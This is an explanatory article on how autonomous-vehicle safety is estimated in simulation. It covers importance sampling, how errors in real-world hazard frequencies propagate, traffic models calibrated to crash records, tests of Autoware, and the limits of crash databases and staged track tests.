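N is the number of simulated runs, and xᵢ is the sequence of events in run i, which has probability p(xᵢ) on real roads and q(xᵢ) in the simulator. The last term, c(xᵢ), is 1 if the run ends in a crash and 0 otherwise.

Suppose that a pedestrian steps out from behind a parked van once in 100,000 passes, and that the tested car hits her one time in five when she does. Engineers using importance sampling could set the simulator so that she steps out in half of the runs. In 1,000 runs there would be about 500 step-outs and 100 crashes. To correct for the inflated step-out rate, they would weight each crash by 0.00001 ÷ 0.5, or 0.00002. The weighted total is 0.002 crashes in 1,000 runs, or 2 crashes per million passes. Without importance sampling, they would have to simulate about 50 million passes to see 100 crashes.

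The saving is real, but the answer depends on p, the real frequency. If engineers get p wrong by a factor of ten, their estimate of the risk is wrong by the same factor:

| Frequency of step-outs used for p | Weight of each simulated crash | Estimated crashes per million passes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.000002 | 0.2 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.00002 | 2 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.0002 | 20 |

Every row uses the same 1,000 simulated runs. A million more would make the estimate more precise but no more accurate, because they don't measure how often people step out from behind vans in a real city. If the fleet has never recorded the event, the rule of three gives only an upper limit on p.

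Errors can also multiply when a hazard takes several steps to develop. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) calculates the weight as a product with one factor for each time step. If a crash needs three unlikely moves in a row, and the traffic model makes each of them twice as likely as it really is, the estimated risk is eight times too high.

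A wrong p matters less when engineers compare two versions of a car on a single hazard, since the error affects both equally. It matters more when each version handles a different hazard better. Suppose version A hits 10 per cent of pedestrians who step out and 40 per cent of fallen loads, while version B hits 20 per cent of each. B is safer if the two hazards are equally common, but A is safer if pedestrians stepping out are ten times as common as fallen loads.

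### Tuning simulated traffic to crash records

The probabilities usually come from a traffic model trained on recorded driving, and such models are least reliable for dangerous events. Liu and Feng (2024), in *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles*, attribute this to the rarity of those events. A neural network learns by averaging the adjustments computed from many examples. If only one example in a million contains information about danger, the other 999,999 mostly add noise to what the network learns about it. Liu and Feng show that, under certain assumptions, the variance of each adjustment is then at least a million times what it would be if the network used only the informative examples.

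Their result assumes that ordinary examples contribute nothing useful on average. That assumption is reasonable for training a simulated car to attack the one being tested, but less so for a world model, which needs ordinary footage to learn what a street looks like. The imbalance between ordinary and rare examples is still hard to dispute. Liu and Feng say it often exceeds a million to one in safety-critical driving data, whereas standard rebalancing methods can handle about a thousand to one. It also gets worse as cars get safer, because they supply fewer failures to learn from.

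Two researchers propose collecting or generating more rare events, building models that generalise better, and keeping cars out of dangerous situations. They are hopeful about generalisation because people learn to drive in under a hundred hours. Keeping cars out of danger doesn't require knowing how often each rare event happens, and Waymo did something similar when it kept its cars off faster roads at times of high flood risk.

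An earlier paper from the same group shows how much importance sampling can reduce the testing needed. In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023) trained simulated vehicles to choose when to make a dangerous move near the tested car. Their training method discards uneventful moments and links the critical ones together, which removed 99.3 per cent of the time steps in one experiment. On a simulated two-lane highway, measuring the car's crash rate to the required precision took 190 million short test drives in ordinary traffic and about 91,000 in the trained traffic. Before the team applied the weights, crashes were roughly 20,000 times as common in the trained traffic.

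Feng and colleagues call the results "unbiased", meaning that the weighted crash rate matches, on average, the rate in their ordinary simulated traffic. They take that traffic to represent the real world because they built it from recorded driving. Another paper by members of the group, published within weeks, casts doubt on this assumption. In *Learning naturalistic driving environment with statistical realism*, Yan, Zou and colleagues (2023) found that a traffic model trained on recorded driving reproduced normal behaviour well, but its simulated vehicles crashed far too often. This error is the opposite of softening outcomes, so learning from logs can make crashes either too frequent or too rare.

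Yan and colleagues corrected the frequency of simulated crashes with a system called NeuralNDE. When its simulated vehicles are about to collide, the program usually steers them apart, but it lets the conflict go ahead with a set probability. The team adjusted that probability to match police crash reports for 2016 to 2020 from a two-lane roundabout in Ann Arbor, Michigan. The simulated roundabout then had 1.25 crashes per 10,000 km, compared with 1.21 at the real one.

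The close match mainly shows that the adjustment worked, because the real crash rate was one of the adjustment's inputs. The match was also possible only because the roundabout had so many crashes. Its crash rate was the fourth highest in Michigan and, per mile, about 65 times the state average that the group later used. An ordinary junction might not have had enough crashes to set the probability.

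Liu, Wang and colleagues have since extended the approach from one roundabout to a small road network, and they model the causes of crashes instead of only their number. At each moment, a simulated driver has a small chance of ignoring one of the six nearest vehicles for a while. The chances start from published research on why crashes happen, which attributes about 41 per cent to failures of recognition and 33 per cent to bad decisions. The team then adjusts them to match real crash statistics:

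R_k = Σ A_ki · I_i

R_k is the number of crashes of type k, A_ki is the number of those crashes that error i causes before the adjustment, and I_i is the factor by which the team scales that error. As an invented example, suppose inattention causes 6 rear-end and 2 side crashes in the simulator, and misjudgement causes 2 rear-end and 4 side crashes. If the real totals are 7 rear-end and 5 side crashes, the team should multiply inattention by 0.9 and misjudgement by 0.8. The factors must stay between 0.5 and 2 in each round, because the relation between errors and crashes is roughly linear only for small changes.

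The simulated human drivers in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) had 2.93 crashes per million miles, compared with 3.00 in Michigan's records. The team sees this as confirming that the simulation is realistic, but, as with NeuralNDE, they had already tuned the simulation to crash statistics. A match in the overall crash rate is also weak evidence that the simulator gets the worst crashes right. There are about 300 crashes for every death at these rates, so a simulator could get the number of deaths badly wrong without much effect on the total.

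The team used the simulator to test Autoware, an open-source driving system, over about 3,500 laps. Autoware had 3.01 crashes per thousand miles, about 1,000 times the human rate. Calibration hardly matters for a result this bad, since even a tenfold error would leave Autoware's crash rate 100 times the human rate. But for a car about as safe as a human driver, an error of a factor of two would decide whether it appeared safer or more dangerous than people. The human benchmarks themselves differ by a factor of about 1.6, as Feng and colleagues used 1.9 crashes per million miles for US drivers and the later work used 3.00 for Michigan.

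The laps also revealed a bug in Autoware that nobody was looking for. When another vehicle edged into a small roundabout at a particular moment, Autoware replanned its path and got stuck. Its developers fixed the bug after the team reported it. Finding such a failure doesn't require an accurate p. But nearly all the danger in this simulator comes from drivers who overlook each other, so it won't show how a car handles a flood or a missing row of cones.

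The team also gave Autoware the exact positions of other road users, so the crash rate excludes crashes caused by perception errors. Liu and colleagues suggest that world models such as NVIDIA's Cosmos could help supply realistic sensor input. Traffic software calibrated to crash records could then determine how often a hazard occurs, and the world model would only have to render it.

### Crash reports, pooled incidents and staged tests

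Police reports record many more crashes than any robotaxi fleet has had, so they are a good source of crash frequencies. They leave out near misses and unreported crashes, and they rarely come with the sensor recordings a world model needs. The Ann Arbor roundabout was unusual in having both police reports and roadside video of its crashes. Yan and colleagues note that most public driving datasets contain no such data.

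US rules require companies to report crashes involving automated vehicles, but the federal file doesn't include mileage. From this file, *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) counts 648 crashes of Waymo cars in self-driving mode between June 2025 and April 2026, including 254 in San Francisco and 74 in Austin. These counts don't show which city is more dangerous for the cars, because Waymo may drive more in San Francisco. To calculate a crash rate, the analysis had to use mileage from Waymo.

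California does require companies that test automated cars to report their miles. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) used those figures to interpret a pool of 565 reports about 75 incidents. Between December 2020 and November 2024, the number of incidents stayed flat while the rate per million miles fell, though the fall was weak enough that chance could easily explain it. A count alone would have hidden any improvement. The pool is also small, with 75 incidents over more than ten years, whereas the federal file has 648 crashes for one company in 11 months. Incidents that attract attention are probably overrepresented, as they are in web video.

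Companies could cover more of the tail by pooling their recordings. In the example with 10,000 kinds of hazard, ten fleets that had each driven 200 million miles would together miss about 14 per cent of the kinds, while each fleet alone would miss about 82 per cent. The gain would be smaller if they all drove in the same few sunny cities. *Navigating the Edge with the State-of-the-Art Insights into Corner Case Identification* (2025), a review of research on rare driving events, reports growing support for sharing data, but finds that even datasets devoted to such events don't capture their full range.

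The people who hold the data are less keen to share it. In interviews for *My Precious Crash Data* (2025), participants justified treating safety-critical recordings as private assets by citing the work of finding and understanding them. Knowing which moments are critical is part of solving the problem, so sharing the clips would give away some of a company's advantage. Participants also worried about legal liability.

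Staged tests can provide events that companies haven't recorded or won't share. Liu and colleagues chose 14 driving skills to test, covering crash types that made up 63.3 per cent of the crashes reported in one Michigan county in 2021, but not the types that made up the rest. Tests of a crash type can also miss some versions of it. In simulation, Autoware never hit a pedestrian at a marked crossing but hit one in 79 per cent of the cases without a crossing.

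The method limits the number of trials by assuming that a car that passes one case will probably pass others with similar speeds and distances. That assumption is riskier for a neural network than for a braking system with simple rules, because a small difference in the scene may change the network's decision.

On a real test track, the team used a dummy car and a dummy child mounted on low robotic platforms that a vehicle can safely run over. A Tesla running version 12.5.5 of its Full Self-Driving software passed all ten tests, five with each dummy. Even if the tests had been a random sample of such encounters, the car could still fail in up to 26 per cent of them. The trials show how the car responds when a child steps out, an event that ordinary logs seldom contain, but they can't measure how often it happens because the engineers decide when the dummy moves.
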